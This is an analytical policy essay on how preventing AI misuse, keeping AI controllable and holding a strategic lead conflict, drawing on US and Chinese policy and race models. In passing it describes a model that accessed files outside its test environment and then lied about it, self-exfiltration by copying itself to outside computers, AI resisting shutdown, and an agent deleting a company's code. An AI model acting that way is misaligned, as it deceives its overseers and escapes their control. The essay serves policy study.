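# Preventing AI misuse, keeping AI controllable and holding a strategic lead: conflicts among three national security goals

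## The three goals and the instruments a state has

States that plan for advanced AI pursue three security goals at once: keeping dangerous capabilities away from people who would use them to do harm, keeping AI systems under human control, and keeping up with rival states or ahead of them. Measures that serve one goal often damage another, so a government that plans for only one can leave its country less safe. Most of the evidence comes from the United States and China, which lead in AI, but any state that builds, buys or regulates the technology faces similar choices.

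Suppose a company tells its government that it has trained an AI model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software. In the company's own tests, the model sometimes misbehaved by trying to access files outside its test environment and then falsely describing what it had done. The best model in a rival state is perhaps four months behind. If the company sells access to everyone, criminals can use the model to break into hospitals and banks, though the people who defend them can use it too. If the state's cyber agency puts the model to work at once, the country uses its lead but relies on a system that its makers do not fully trust. If everyone waits until engineers understand the misbehaviour, the rival may catch up.

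The American government faced something close to this in 2026, when the AI company Anthropic unveiled Claude Mythos Preview, a model with powerful cyber capabilities. On his first day back in office in 2025, President Trump had scrapped a rule that made companies submit their safety tests to the government. Mythos changed the White House's thinking, CIO Dive reported, and in June 2026 Trump signed an order on early government access to such models. *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight*, a Council on Foreign Relations analysis, presents the order as an attempt to buy time, so that defenders get the new capabilities before adversaries do.

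### Misuse, misalignment, loss of control and strategic lead

Misuse means deliberately using an AI system to do harm, as when an extortion gang has a model find a way into a water utility's network. It doesn't include accidental harm, such as when a hospital trusts a wrong AI diagnosis. What counts as harm depends partly on who is judging. When one state's spies use AI to break into another's foreign ministry, the victim considers it misuse, while the spies consider it part of their job.

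Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims, or behaves in ways, that its developers and operators did not intend. *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gives two laboratory examples. In one, researchers trained a robotic arm to grasp objects, using feedback from people who watched through a camera. The arm found a loophole in its reward: it learned to place itself between the camera and the object, which looked like grasping. In the other, an agent learned to cross obstacle courses in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the right-hand edge. Its reward was sound, but its training had never required it to distinguish "get the coin" from "go right".

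Ordinary unreliability is different from misalignment, in which a system has learned the wrong goal. In 1991 a timing error in a Patriot missile battery let through an Iraqi Scud that killed 28 American soldiers, but the software had not learned a wrong goal. Greater capability usually helps a system that is merely weak, whereas CNAS points out that it can make a misaligned one worse, since a targeting system that has learned to pick the wrong targets becomes better at finding them. Testing may not reveal misalignment, because a system with the wrong goal can behave exactly like one with the right goal until conditions change.

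Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. Misalignment does not always lead to it. For example, anyone could have switched off the coin-seeking agent. One route that worries CNAS is self-exfiltration, in which a model copies itself to outside computers and runs there on its own, leaving its operators few ways to change or stop it. It can do this only if it has hacking skill and a network connection, and the defences are too weak to stop it. CNAS judged that as recently as 2025, models lacked the skill and autonomy to do this against reasonably secured systems, but their cyber capabilities have improved fast since. The ability to find software flaws, described in the opening example, therefore matters for control as well as for crime.

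A strategic lead is an advantage over rival states in AI capability or in its military and economic use. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company OpenAI, uses a thought experiment about submarines to illustrate what such a lead might be worth. Nuclear-armed submarines deter attack because enemies cannot find them. If AI made research on undersea sensing ten times faster by 2030, the following decade would bring a century's worth of progress at the old rate, within the service life of submarines that the US Navy is only now building. The paper assigns no probability to this scenario, which also assumes that a navy could turn laboratory results into working equipment at that speed. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy interviewed for the paper, gives reason to doubt that assumption. He said that AI's military impact depends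 mainly on how well armed forces absorb it, which means that a state with the best model could still trail in using it.

### Accident, misuse and structure

Analysts once sorted the risks of AI into two boxes, misuse and accidents. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued that both boxes direct attention to the last step before the harm, to the person who misused the technology or the system that malfunctioned, and miss the pressures that made the harm likely. They called what was missing structural risk. Their historical example is the European railway network before 1914. On one prominent account of the war's origins, interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilise, and so helped to bring on a war that few of them had sought. The trains worked as intended, and nobody misused them. (Historians still argue over how much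 the railways mattered.)

Their more recent example is the Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in early 2018. Commentators at first treated the death as a plain accident and blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that a car that braked too readily would look bad beside competitors' cars, and they were under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. A better vision system would not have removed that pressure.

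Preventing misuse matches one of these categories directly. Keeping AI controllable falls mostly under accidents, which also include failures like the Patriot's. The strategic lead has no category because it is an aim, not a kind of harm, but competition for it is a source of structural risk. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, who expected the United States to pursue autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so first and gained an advantage by operating "at machine speed".

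Some people object to the word "accident." In the comments on a blog post, *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, one reader took the post to mean that harm from negligence is not an accident, even if nobody intended it. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. "Misalignment" avoids this dispute because it describes how a system behaves and leaves open who is at fault.

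### Models, weights and chips

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The same model can draft contracts and search a bank's software for security holes, so a government cannot ban the dangerous product and keep the useful one. Official definitions vary. In 2024 the Biden administration defined frontier models by their scores on widely accepted public tests and similar assessments. The White House's June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, has a narrower category, the "covered frontier model", which depends on classified tests of cyber capability and a decision by the director of the National Security Agency. Under that definition, a model that deceived its operators or helped someone grow a pathogen would not qualify unless it was also good at hacking.

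A model's weights are the numbers, as many as trillions in the largest networks, that training produces and that determine how the model behaves. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access can watch for abuse and cut off a customer. If it publishes the weights instead, the model becomes an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and modify. Users can then remove the safeguards that block prohibited uses, and nobody can recall the copies.

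Compute is the processing power, mostly from specialised chips, that developers need to train and run models. According to Pruet and colleagues, training the largest models of early 2026 took more than ten billion times as much compute as training the largest of 2010. They also put the number of AI chips in the United States at more than five million. Compute still matters after training, because many models give better answers when they use more of it on each problem. A country short of chips will therefore struggle both to train a frontier model and to run one at scale, which is the reasoning behind export controls on chips. Export controls are legal limits on selling or transferring goods or know-how abroad, and they can also cover models and chipmaking machines.

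In late 2026, frontier models work as agents. Given a goal, they plan, write and run code, and correct their own mistakes with little supervision. They often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades. They are also very good at finding security flaws. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in September that the big AI companies know their models could carry out potentially catastrophic cyberattacks, and that they signed a letter calling for "collective action". Methods for aligning and monitoring these models remain imperfect.

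### What a state can do

Chip controls deny rivals advanced chips and the equipment to make them. The Trump administration's *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025 and listed in AGORA's archive of AI policy documents as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), proposes extending controls from the main chipmaking machines to their components, and using location checks on chips to catch smuggling. The United States and its allies can try this because they hold near-monopolies on many steps of production. The controls work only if the allies cooperate, and the plan threatens tariffs and other penalties against allies that sell what the United States withholds.

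Testing before release lets officials learn what a model can do before the public does. In the United States this testing is voluntary, and the June 2026 order, by its own terms, cannot be read as authorising a licensing requirement.

Procurement gives a government the leverage of a large customer. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (June 2026) directs defence and intelligence agencies to bring in the most advanced models from several suppliers and to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies.

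Secrecy covers classified test results and the protection of model weights from theft. In the same memorandum, the White House offers willing companies help with vetting staff, securing data centres and resisting malicious distillation, in which an outsider trains its own model on the answers of a better one. Funding can serve any of the goals. The Action Plan calls for the Pentagon's research agency to run a programme on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and AI control.

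Sabotage means damaging a rival's AI project, for instance by hacking its data centres, and some strategists want to use the threat of it as a standing deterrent. Treaties are the slowest instrument. Zwetsloot and Dafoe list what international rules on AI would require: a shared definition of the problem, agreement on where to draw lines, technical means of monitoring them and the political means to punish violators. They add that even rivals have sometimes managed this, citing the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union. American policy on cooperation with China was mixed in late 2026. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported the president's refusal in October, despite progress at a summit with Xi Jinping. A month later, IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap* (2026) listed a dialogue with China among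 Washington's recent initiatives.

A state mostly applies these instruments to technology that it does not build. Private companies train the frontier models and employ most of the people who understand them. Axios noted that, with very light federal regulation, the companies also decide when to report worrying behaviour. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the accord that six of them signed with Trump in September 2026 is voluntary and concerns internal controls, audits and board oversight. Companies have a commercial reason to want models that behave as intended. But they also compete fiercely for customers, and CNAS doubts that they can easily justify moving scarce staff and compute from that competition to problems that may arise later. Outsiders can hardly tell whether a company is doing enough. In the opening example, the government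 knew about the misbehaviour only because the company chose to report it.

### What governments have declared

All three goals appear in official texts. In October 2024 the Biden administration issued the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, which Trump has since rescinded. Its first objective was that the United States "must lead the world's development of safe, secure, and trustworthy AI". It named "deliberate misuse and accidents" as sources of risk, and it ordered voluntary tests of whether models could aid cyberattacks, speed up work on biological or chemical weapons, or act maliciously on their own. The Biden White House also argued that the goals support one another, because American leadership would help like-minded countries work together to limit misuse and accidents.

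The White House's Action Plan of July 2025 puts the strategic lead first. Its introduction says that "America is in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. To prevent misuse, the text archived by AGORA calls for testing frontier models for cyber and weapons risks, and for screening orders of synthetic DNA so that nobody can buy the makings of a pathogen unnoticed. On control, it acknowledges that experts understand the inner workings of frontier models poorly, and treats this as a practical problem because unpredictable systems are hard to use in defence, where lives are at stake. The plan also encourages open-weight models, partly for their "geostrategic value", although a developer that publishes its weights can no longer cut off a dangerous user.

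The memorandum of June 2026 seeks "a decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries" and requires that military and intelligence AI be steerable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed", which is nearly the opposite of loss of control. But it also requires that no company be able, without government approval, to disable or alter a system on which American forces depend. A developer's ability to shut down a misbehaving model therefore counts as a safeguard under the definition of controllability but as a vulnerability under the contract terms.

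Observers disagree about where the two June documents leave American policy. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees a more careful, custodial stance after a period in which companies operated fairly freely. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, objects in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* that the new memorandum has no equivalent to the framework that accompanied the 2024 memorandum, which banned certain uses and set minimum safeguards. Both can be right, because Washington has become more worried about what outsiders might do with powerful models while placing fewer detailed limits on its own agencies.

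Britain divides the goals among institutions. Its AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 is about growth and national capability, and calls for a twentyfold increase in public compute by 2030. The government's AI Security Institute studies misuse and control. Its published research agenda for outside scientists includes the question of whether detectors can catch a model that lies convincingly.

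In 2017, China's State Council called for the country to become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which Chinese authorities released in September 2025, includes both weapons-related misuse and the loss of human control among the risks of AI. CNAS reports that Beijing sees AI as central to modern conflict and as a chance to disrupt American superiority, and that the People's Liberation Army has been looking to build language models into its command and intelligence systems.

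## What it means for the three goals to conflict

Official texts that list all three goals seldom specify which should take priority when they conflict. How to resolve a conflict depends on its cause. Extra money would help a laboratory with too few engineers for both safety research and new models, but it would not resolve the conflict in the June 2026 memorandum between keeping military AI controllable and barring companies from disabling it.

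### Resources, instruments and reactions

Goals conflict over resources when one uses money, people, chips or time that another needs. An engineer who studies why a model deceives its operators cannot spend the same week making it faster. A bigger budget eases this kind of conflict, but only slowly when too few people understand frontier models.

A conflict over instruments arises when a single measure helps one goal and harms another, as with the rule on disabling military AI. Redesigning the measure can resolve some of these conflicts. If the armed forces held the off switch instead of the company, officers could stop a faulty system without the risk that the company would disable a working one. But a developer that publishes a model's weights cannot let honest researchers download them while keeping criminals out.

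Goals can also conflict because a measure that works at first may stop working once a rival responds. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, describes the classic example, the security dilemma, in which one country sees another's defensive weapons as a threat and arms itself in turn. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, applied similar reasoning to AI in a 2025 policy paper with Alexandr Wang and Dan Hendrycks. According to Slashdot's *Eric Schmidt Argues Against a 'Manhattan Project for AGI'*, they warned that an aggressive American bid for exclusive control of superintelligent AI could provoke fierce retaliation from China, perhaps a cyberattack. Such a project could meet every technical target and still leave the country less safe. More money or better design would not prevent this, because the outcome depends on what the rival believes and fears.

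### Eight instruments against three goals

Most instruments have mixed effects. The marks in the table are judgements about how each instrument would probably affect a leading AI state that uses it. "Unclear" often means that the effect depends on how a rival responds.

| Instrument | Preventing misuse | Keeping AI controllable | Strategic lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Export controls on chips | Unclear: fewer foreign developers can train dangerous models, but a resentful rival may refuse to help stop their spread | Unclear: developers could use a longer lead for safety work or simply go faster | Help: rivals have less compute |
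| Compulsory testing before release | Help: officials can hold back a model that would assist an attack | Help: tests catch some misbehaviour | Harm: releases wait while rivals carry on |
| Publishing model weights | Harm: users can remove the safeguards | Unclear: outside researchers can study the model, but nobody can switch off every copy | Unclear: foreign users may come to rely on it, but rivals get it free |
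| Protecting weights from theft | Help: criminals cannot run a stolen copy without safeguards | Help: the same barriers hinder a model that tries to copy itself out | Help: rivals must train their own |
| Rapid military adoption | Unclear: cyber defenders gain tools, but more people have access to them | Harm: forces come to depend on systems that engineers do not yet understand | Help: the advantage comes from use |
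| Threats to sabotage a rival's project | Unclear: they might prevent a dangerous model but do nothing about those already in circulation | Unclear: the rival might slow down, or hide its work and hurry | Unclear: the rival may not believe the threat |
| An agreement with a rival to limit the pace | Help: defenders get time to repair flaws | Help: researchers get time to study the models they have | Harm: the leading state gives up some of its advantage, and more if the rival cheats |
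| Public funding for research on AI control | Unclear: a model that follows instructions more reliably also does so for a criminal | Help: operators get better ways to correct and restrain a system | Unclear: armed forces can use reliable systems sooner, but rivals can copy published methods |

The size of an effect can matter more than its direction. A state four months ahead of its rival loses little of its lead by testing for a week, but all of it by testing for six months. Chip controls are rated a plain "help" under strategic lead because there is a large advantage to protect. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, writes in Foreign Affairs that American firms control roughly 70 per cent of the world's AI compute and Chinese firms around 10 per cent. The doubt about sabotage comes from *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, in which a RAND researcher argues that neither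 country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons.

A state that builds no frontier models would fill in the table differently. Sebastian Mallaby, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, says in *The AI Trilemma + Open-Weight Proliferation + the “Singularity Delusion”*, a podcast interview from June 2026, that he would advise a European leader to forget about complete independence, which even the United States lacks. He would instead strengthen the points where others depend on Europe, such as the Dutch company ASML's chipmaking machines. For a country without frontier models of its own, a strategic lead means enough bargaining power to secure a supply of them. Joining an American export control might reduce or increase that power, depending on what the country gets in return.

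### RAND's five problems

In March 2025 Jim Mitre of RAND, an American research organisation, asked a Senate subcommittee what the government would do if an AI company could produce the equivalent of a million top programmers on demand. His testimony, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, drew on a paper of the same name he wrote with Joel Predd. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or surpasses people across a wide variety of mental tasks.

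Mitre and Predd describe two problems that concern the strategic lead. The first, wonder weapons, is the sudden arrival of a decisive capability, such as a cyber strike so thorough that the victim cannot strike back. The second, systemic shifts, would come more gradually. AGI might change what wins wars, for instance by favouring forces that search over forces that hide, and the history of military innovation suggests that those who adopt an innovation well gain more than those who invent it.

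Empowered nonexperts are a misuse problem. An AI acting as a "malicious mentor" could guide an amateur through making a weapon, although Mitre adds that knowing how to build one is not the same as building it. Artificial entities are systems autonomous enough to count as actors in their own right. In the extreme case they would resist being switched off, which would be a loss of control. Instability, the fifth problem, has no counterpart among the three goals. States racing for AGI might cause the war they hoped to deter, and Mitre thinks their beliefs about the technology could matter as much as the technology itself.

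In a June 2025 talk on the paper to SMA (2025), a research programme that supports American military planners, Mitre stressed that progress on one problem could make others worse. It is easy to think of examples. A state that wants a cyber wonder weapon must train models to break into secure networks, and a model with that skill is better able to break out of the network that confines it. If the state keeps the project secret, its rivals may assume the worst about its progress. Confining powerful models to a few trusted laboratories keeps them away from amateurs, but a rival may see those laboratories as the likely source of a wonder weapon.

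Reducing instability can also increase the risk of misuse. Mallaby suggests that somewhat stronger Chinese AI might steady relations between the superpowers, as nuclear parity did in the Cold War. But he also expects that China, given its current behaviour, would openly release the weights of a model as capable as Mythos, and that every criminal organisation in the world would then have it.

### Can a state pursue the goals separately?

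Examples like these support a more general claim, that a state cannot safely pursue each goal on its own. The argument for it has four premises:

1. The same models, companies and chips bear on all three goals.
2. Some measures that advance one goal set back another.
3. Rivals respond to what a state does, and their responses affect goals other than the one the state had in mind.
4. A bad enough failure on one goal can wipe out success on the others.

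If these are true, officials who judge each measure by a single goal will sometimes choose one that leaves the country worse off.

The first premise holds for frontier models, because their hacking skill matters for crime, defence and control, but it does not hold for everything a government does about AI. For example, screening orders for synthetic DNA hinders would-be bioterrorists without slowing any developer or changing any model, so a health ministry could run the scheme by itself. The second premise requires only a few bad cases, such as compulsory testing and rapid military adoption.

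Evidence for the third premise is harder to interpret. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that American efforts to slow Chinese developers risk a conflict and upend progress towards a global framework for AI safety. Yet CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) records that Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks. The chip controls had by then been in place for more than three years. A rival's existing plans are also easy to mistake for a reaction. Dan Kurtz-Phelan, who interviewed Mallaby, pointed out that Xi had been pushing for home-made chips long before the controls.

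A rival's reaction also need not be hostile. Michael Chase and William Marcellino of RAND argue in *Incentives for U.S.-China Conflict, Competition, and Cooperation* (2025) that neither the United States nor China can manage the risks of AGI misuse alone. In the game model in Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), shared dangers can create conditions for cooperation. The third premise is therefore safest in a weak form, in which a state has to consider its rival's response but cannot assume that it will be bad.

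How far the fourth premise holds depends on how severe a failure could be. CNAS lists large-scale misalignment or loss of control among five ways in which AGI could shift power between the United States and China, along with economic growth and new military capabilities. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, calls the contest for AGI a "suicide race" because it argues that nobody could control the winner's system. If that is right, no lead is worth having without control. But most failures so far have been much smaller. When an AI agent deletes a company's code, it harms the company but hardly changes the country's position, so success on the other goals can make up for it.

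There is still a case for weighing measures together. Several institutions can divide the work, as they do in Britain, provided that somebody compares the effects. CNAS expects rivalry and the need for coordination to remain in constant tension, and tells policymakers to manage that tension without hoping to resolve it. For example, it advises Washington to open diplomatic channels with China on AI, but also to prepare to steal AGI technology if China gets it first. Chinese diplomats who read both recommendations might doubt the purpose of the channels.

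### The case that the goals support one another

Some researchers think that a state needs safety in order to win, and that talk of conflict misses this larger point. Jackson (2026) makes the case in detail in a RAND paper, *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*. He expects damaging incidents to become a regular feature of life with advanced AI, because developers are putting unpredictable agents into complicated systems whose parts already fail in ways nobody foresees. A country's gain from AI is then what remains after subtracting the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption. Jackson borrows an image from the political scientist Jeffrey Ding to describe a sprint to advanced AI followed by a marathon of using it. During the marathon, he argues, a country that has suffered less damage may overtake one that started earlier.

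How soon a more careful country catches up depends on how much damage failures do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that country A gains 100 units a year from advanced AI and loses 40 to failures, while the more careful country B starts two years later, gains 80 and loses 10. A is 120 units ahead when B starts, and B closes the gap by only ten a year, so it takes twelve years to catch up. If A loses 70 units a year to failures instead of 40, B catches up in a year and a half. Jackson likewise argues that resilience matters more as the risks become more severe and spread more easily. If failures do little damage, a government would need a great deal of patience to prefer B's policy.

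Safety can also speed up adoption. Jackson cites a 2026 Deloitte survey of companies already using AI, in which only one in five had a mature way of governing autonomous agents. Mallaby expects everybody to be slowed down by governance questions, such as whether customers have agreed to let an AI process their data and who is liable if something goes wrong. A hospital or an army that trusts a system can start using it sooner. If the country that uses AI most widely wins, as Mallaby believes, engineers who make AI dependable are contributing to the lead.

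This argument depends on two conditions. First, the careless party has to suffer the harm its carelessness causes, and often it does not. When criminals use one country's open-weight model against hospitals in another, the developer's home state may lose nothing. Second, the competition has to last a long time. Mallaby uses the term "singularity delusion" for the view, which he thinks is particularly strong at Anthropic, that the first developer to reach AGI will improve it so fast that nobody can ever catch up. A government that held this view would still have reason to worry about losing control of AI, but little reason to prepare for a long competition.

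Protecting model weights from theft looks like the clearest case of a measure that serves all three goals. AI Frontiers' *Uncontained AGI Would Replace Humanity* explains that theft or a leak spreads a model as surely as open release does. The same security measures hinder criminals, rival states and a model that tries to copy itself elsewhere. But they cost money and interfere with researchers' work, so a conflict over resources remains.

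*Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) argues that people will benefit from AI only if they keep meaningful agency alongside it, and that nobody can build the institutions for this unless relations among rivals are stable enough. On this view, stability comes first in practice and is more than a by-product of good policy on the other goals. This argument also counts against seeking a lead in ways that frighten the rival.

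### Mallaby's trilemma

Mallaby and Sebastian Elbaum, his colleague at the Council on Foreign Relations, use a different set of three goals in *The AI Trilemma* (Foreign Affairs, February 2026): national, economic and societal security. In the June interview, Mallaby described the goals as staying ahead of China, keeping innovation alive and calming an anxious public. In a trilemma, a government can achieve any two goals only by sacrificing the third.

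A government that favours national and economic security lets companies build fast under few rules, and the public bears the danger. Washington in 2025, after Trump scrapped the rule on safety tests, fits this description. A government that favours national and societal security holds powerful models back, and the companies that sell them lose revenue. The administration did something like this to Anthropic in spring 2026, when it restricted Mythos, allowed a broader release and then told the company to withdraw the model. It left alone an OpenAI model that Mallaby considers quite powerful at hacking too. A government that favoured economic and societal security would let companies sell chips and models freely abroad while it spent heavily on protecting its citizens, but rivals would catch up sooner.

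Elbaum and Mallaby propose a risk tax. In general, a tax on risk makes a dangerous activity more expensive without banning it, and the revenue can pay for testing or defence, which eases conflicts over resources. It does less about rivals, because Chinese developers would not pay an American tax. Officials would also have to price dangers that nobody can yet measure well. In the interview, Mallaby also calls for a blunter measure, a federal authority with compulsory powers to test frontier models and block dangerous ones, much as the Food and Drug Administration does with medicines.

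The corners of Mallaby's trilemma differ from the three goals of preventing misuse, keeping AI controllable and holding a lead. Economic growth and public anxiety each have a corner, but loss of control does not. The national security corner covers both the contest with China and the danger from criminals and terrorists, although Mallaby insists elsewhere that these are separate problems. He says Trump administration officials talk at length about staying ahead of China but have "zero to say" about dangerous AI spreading to everyone else. He would loosen the chip controls slightly if China agreed to work jointly against that spread. Both sides of that trade fall under national security, so the trilemma does not show it.

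The value of a lead also depends on the goal. In Goldsmith's *The Many Challenges of AI Safety*, another interview from 2026, Mallaby doubted that being six months ahead of China was a major geopolitical advantage, because he had been thinking of drone swarms and other weapons that an adversary could wait for. But he acknowledged that six months with a model like Mythos might be enough to harden American systems before China had an equivalent. A policy that looks weak as a way to stay ahead could therefore be worth keeping as a defence against hackers.

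Other writers choose different sets of three goals. Social Europe's *Democracy, Control, or Competitiveness* (2026) includes democracy. Mathias Risse of Harvard looks for technological power, governance and a commitment to rights, and finds that China, the United States and the European Union each have at most two. Neither set includes national security.

### Does the national security frame distort the problem?

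Daniel Drezner, a political scientist, complained in Foreign Affairs (2024) that everything from climate change to critical minerals to AI now counts as national security. In his view, the foreign policy establishment adds problems to the list and does not remove old ones. Even in the 1990s, when the United States had few obvious rivals, security scholars could not agree on what "national security" meant. International relations theorists use the term "securitisation" for the process in which officials turn a political problem into a security threat and so gain support for secrecy and emergency powers.

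Labeling AI a national security issue directs attention to enemies. As in Mallaby's complaint about Washington, officials who think mainly about China can overlook a danger that would remain if China were friendly. Secrecy can also make AI less safe, because outside scientists cannot check the government's tests of a model or learn from the failures when those tests are classified. And a security agency has no particular reason to care about workers who lose their jobs to AI, or about citizens whose own government uses it to watch them, though both may matter more to the public than a rival's progress does.

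Part of the problem is a security matter on any definition. Mallaby told Goldsmith that the administration changed course over Mythos less because of China than because it feared chaos at home, with hackers loose on the internet and the banking system in danger. A government could act on that fear without a theory of great-power rivalry. It could treat only particular capabilities, such as breaking into a bank's network, as security matters and leave the rest of AI to ordinary politics. That distinction would be hard to maintain for a general-purpose model.

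## How competition for a lead affects caution

In the opening example, a company has a powerful model that sometimes misbehaves, and its nearest rival is four months behind. Each week the company spends testing the model shortens its lead by a week, whereas without a rival it could test for a year and lose only revenue. Researchers can use game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to estimate how much caution such a developer will give up.

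### The race to the precipice

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams, which could be companies or states, competing to build the first very powerful AI. The race has four steps:

1. Chance gives each team a capability, c, somewhere between zero and a fixed maximum.
2. Each team chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
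3. The team with the highest value of c − s builds its AI first, so precautions cost speed.
4. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s. With probability 1 − s it causes a disaster that harms every team equally.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

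Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by a gap Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the follower can overtake only by setting its own safety level below s − Δ, so overtaking is worth just under s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The follower does better by overtaking if s − Δ > (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > Δ/e. The leader therefore chooses s = Δ/e, or complete safety if Δ/e is 1 or more. This is the highest safety level that gives the follower no reason to overtake, and a lower one would add risk without any benefit to the leader.

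Suppose the gap between the leader and the follower is 0.3, which is 30 per cent of the speed that a team could gain by dropping all its precautions. If enmity is 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70 per cent. If enmity is 0.5, the leader chooses 0.6, and the chance falls to 40 per cent. If enmity is 0.3 or less, the leader can choose complete safety. The team that started ahead wins in all these cases, but when enmity is above 0.3 it takes fewer precautions because the follower might overtake it.

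Armstrong and colleagues also analyse races in which each team knows only its own capability, and races in which no team knows any team's capability, including its own. The table shows the results of their formulas for capabilities between 0 and 2 and an enmity of 1, averaged over all the gaps in capability between teams that could arise by chance.

| What the teams know | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
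| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams usually increases the danger, partly because the top two are more likely to be close together. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and differ widely in it. Only weak teams then take risks, and the best of five teams is seldom weak.

The three researchers were surprised to find that having more information can make teams less cautious. A team that knows nothing about its own position can't tell whether cutting corners would win the race or just make a victory more dangerous, so it holds back. A team that knows its position has less reason for such caution. When teams are less hostile, disaster can be more likely if they know only their own capability than if they know everybody's, the reverse of the ranking for more hostile teams. With two teams,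 an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities between 0 and 0.5, the chance of disaster is 78 per cent if teams know only their own capability and 67 per cent if they know everybody's.

These percentages depend on strong assumptions, so they are not forecasts. In the model, the team in front always wins, only the winner's precautions matter, and no team would rather have a disaster than see a rival succeed. Teams choose their safety level once, cannot make agreements, and know exactly how dangerous their own AI is, which no AI developer knows at present. Added caution also slows a team at a fixed rate. If complete safety slowed teams only half as much, a leader with a gap of 0.3 and an enmity of 1 could choose a safety level of 0.6 instead of 0.3. Halving the enmity would have the same effect, so in this model testing methods that halve the slowdown do as much good as diplomacy that achieves this.

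### What later models change

Real research involves luck, so a slightly better laboratory can still come second. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, model this luck with a number m, the decisiveness of the race. A state's chance of winning is 1/(1 + exp(−md)), where d is its lead after subtracting what it gives up for its precautions. If m is 2, a state with a lead of 0.1 wins 55 per cent of the time, and if m is 50 it wins 99 per cent. Higher decisiveness usually makes the race more dangerous, because a small reduction in safety then greatly improves a state's chance of winning.

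Decisiveness also affects whether it is safer for states to know about each other's progress. With that knowledge, some states find that they are far apart and take more care, while others find that they are close and cut corners. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, open knowledge is safer than private knowledge when decisiveness (m) is below about 6, and more dangerous above that. The earlier model, in which the best score always wins, is the case of infinite decisiveness.

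The race for the atomic bomb illustrates this. Around 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed enough for American officials to forecast when they would have a bomb. Work sped up under heavy secrecy, and the Trinity test went ahead although some physicists still worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. The missile race of the 1950s illustrates the danger of private knowledge. The Soviet premier Nikita Khrushchev boasted of turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four.

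The researchers chose these cases to illustrate a theory, so the cases cannot test it. The missile case is mainly about building too many weapons and offers little evidence about building them carelessly. It is also hard to say how decisive a race for AI would be. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a race to be highly decisive when the technology is an iteration of an existing one, as most new frontier models are. But nobody has yet won anything like the prize in the race model, and a state that leads in AI research may still be slow to put AI to use.

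The extended model also drops the assumption that only the winner's precautions matter. If the loser runs dangerous tests too, each state gets only part of the benefit of its own caution, so it invests less in caution. This is closer to AI, where a company in second or third place still trains and operates powerful systems.

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, models two states that decide when to deploy a risky technology and may wait until they have learned to use it more safely. In the model, better safety research does not always lower the total risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state could deploy a powerful system with a 20 per cent chance of disaster or a weaker one with a 5 per cent chance. It thinks 20 per cent is too dangerous and chooses the weaker system. Engineers then cut the powerful system's risk to 12 per cent, which the state is willing to accept,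 so it switches systems and its risk rises from 5 to 12 per cent. Economists call this risk compensation. Small safety improvements to systems nobody yet dares to use can therefore backfire, although cutting the risk to 3 per cent would have benefited everybody.

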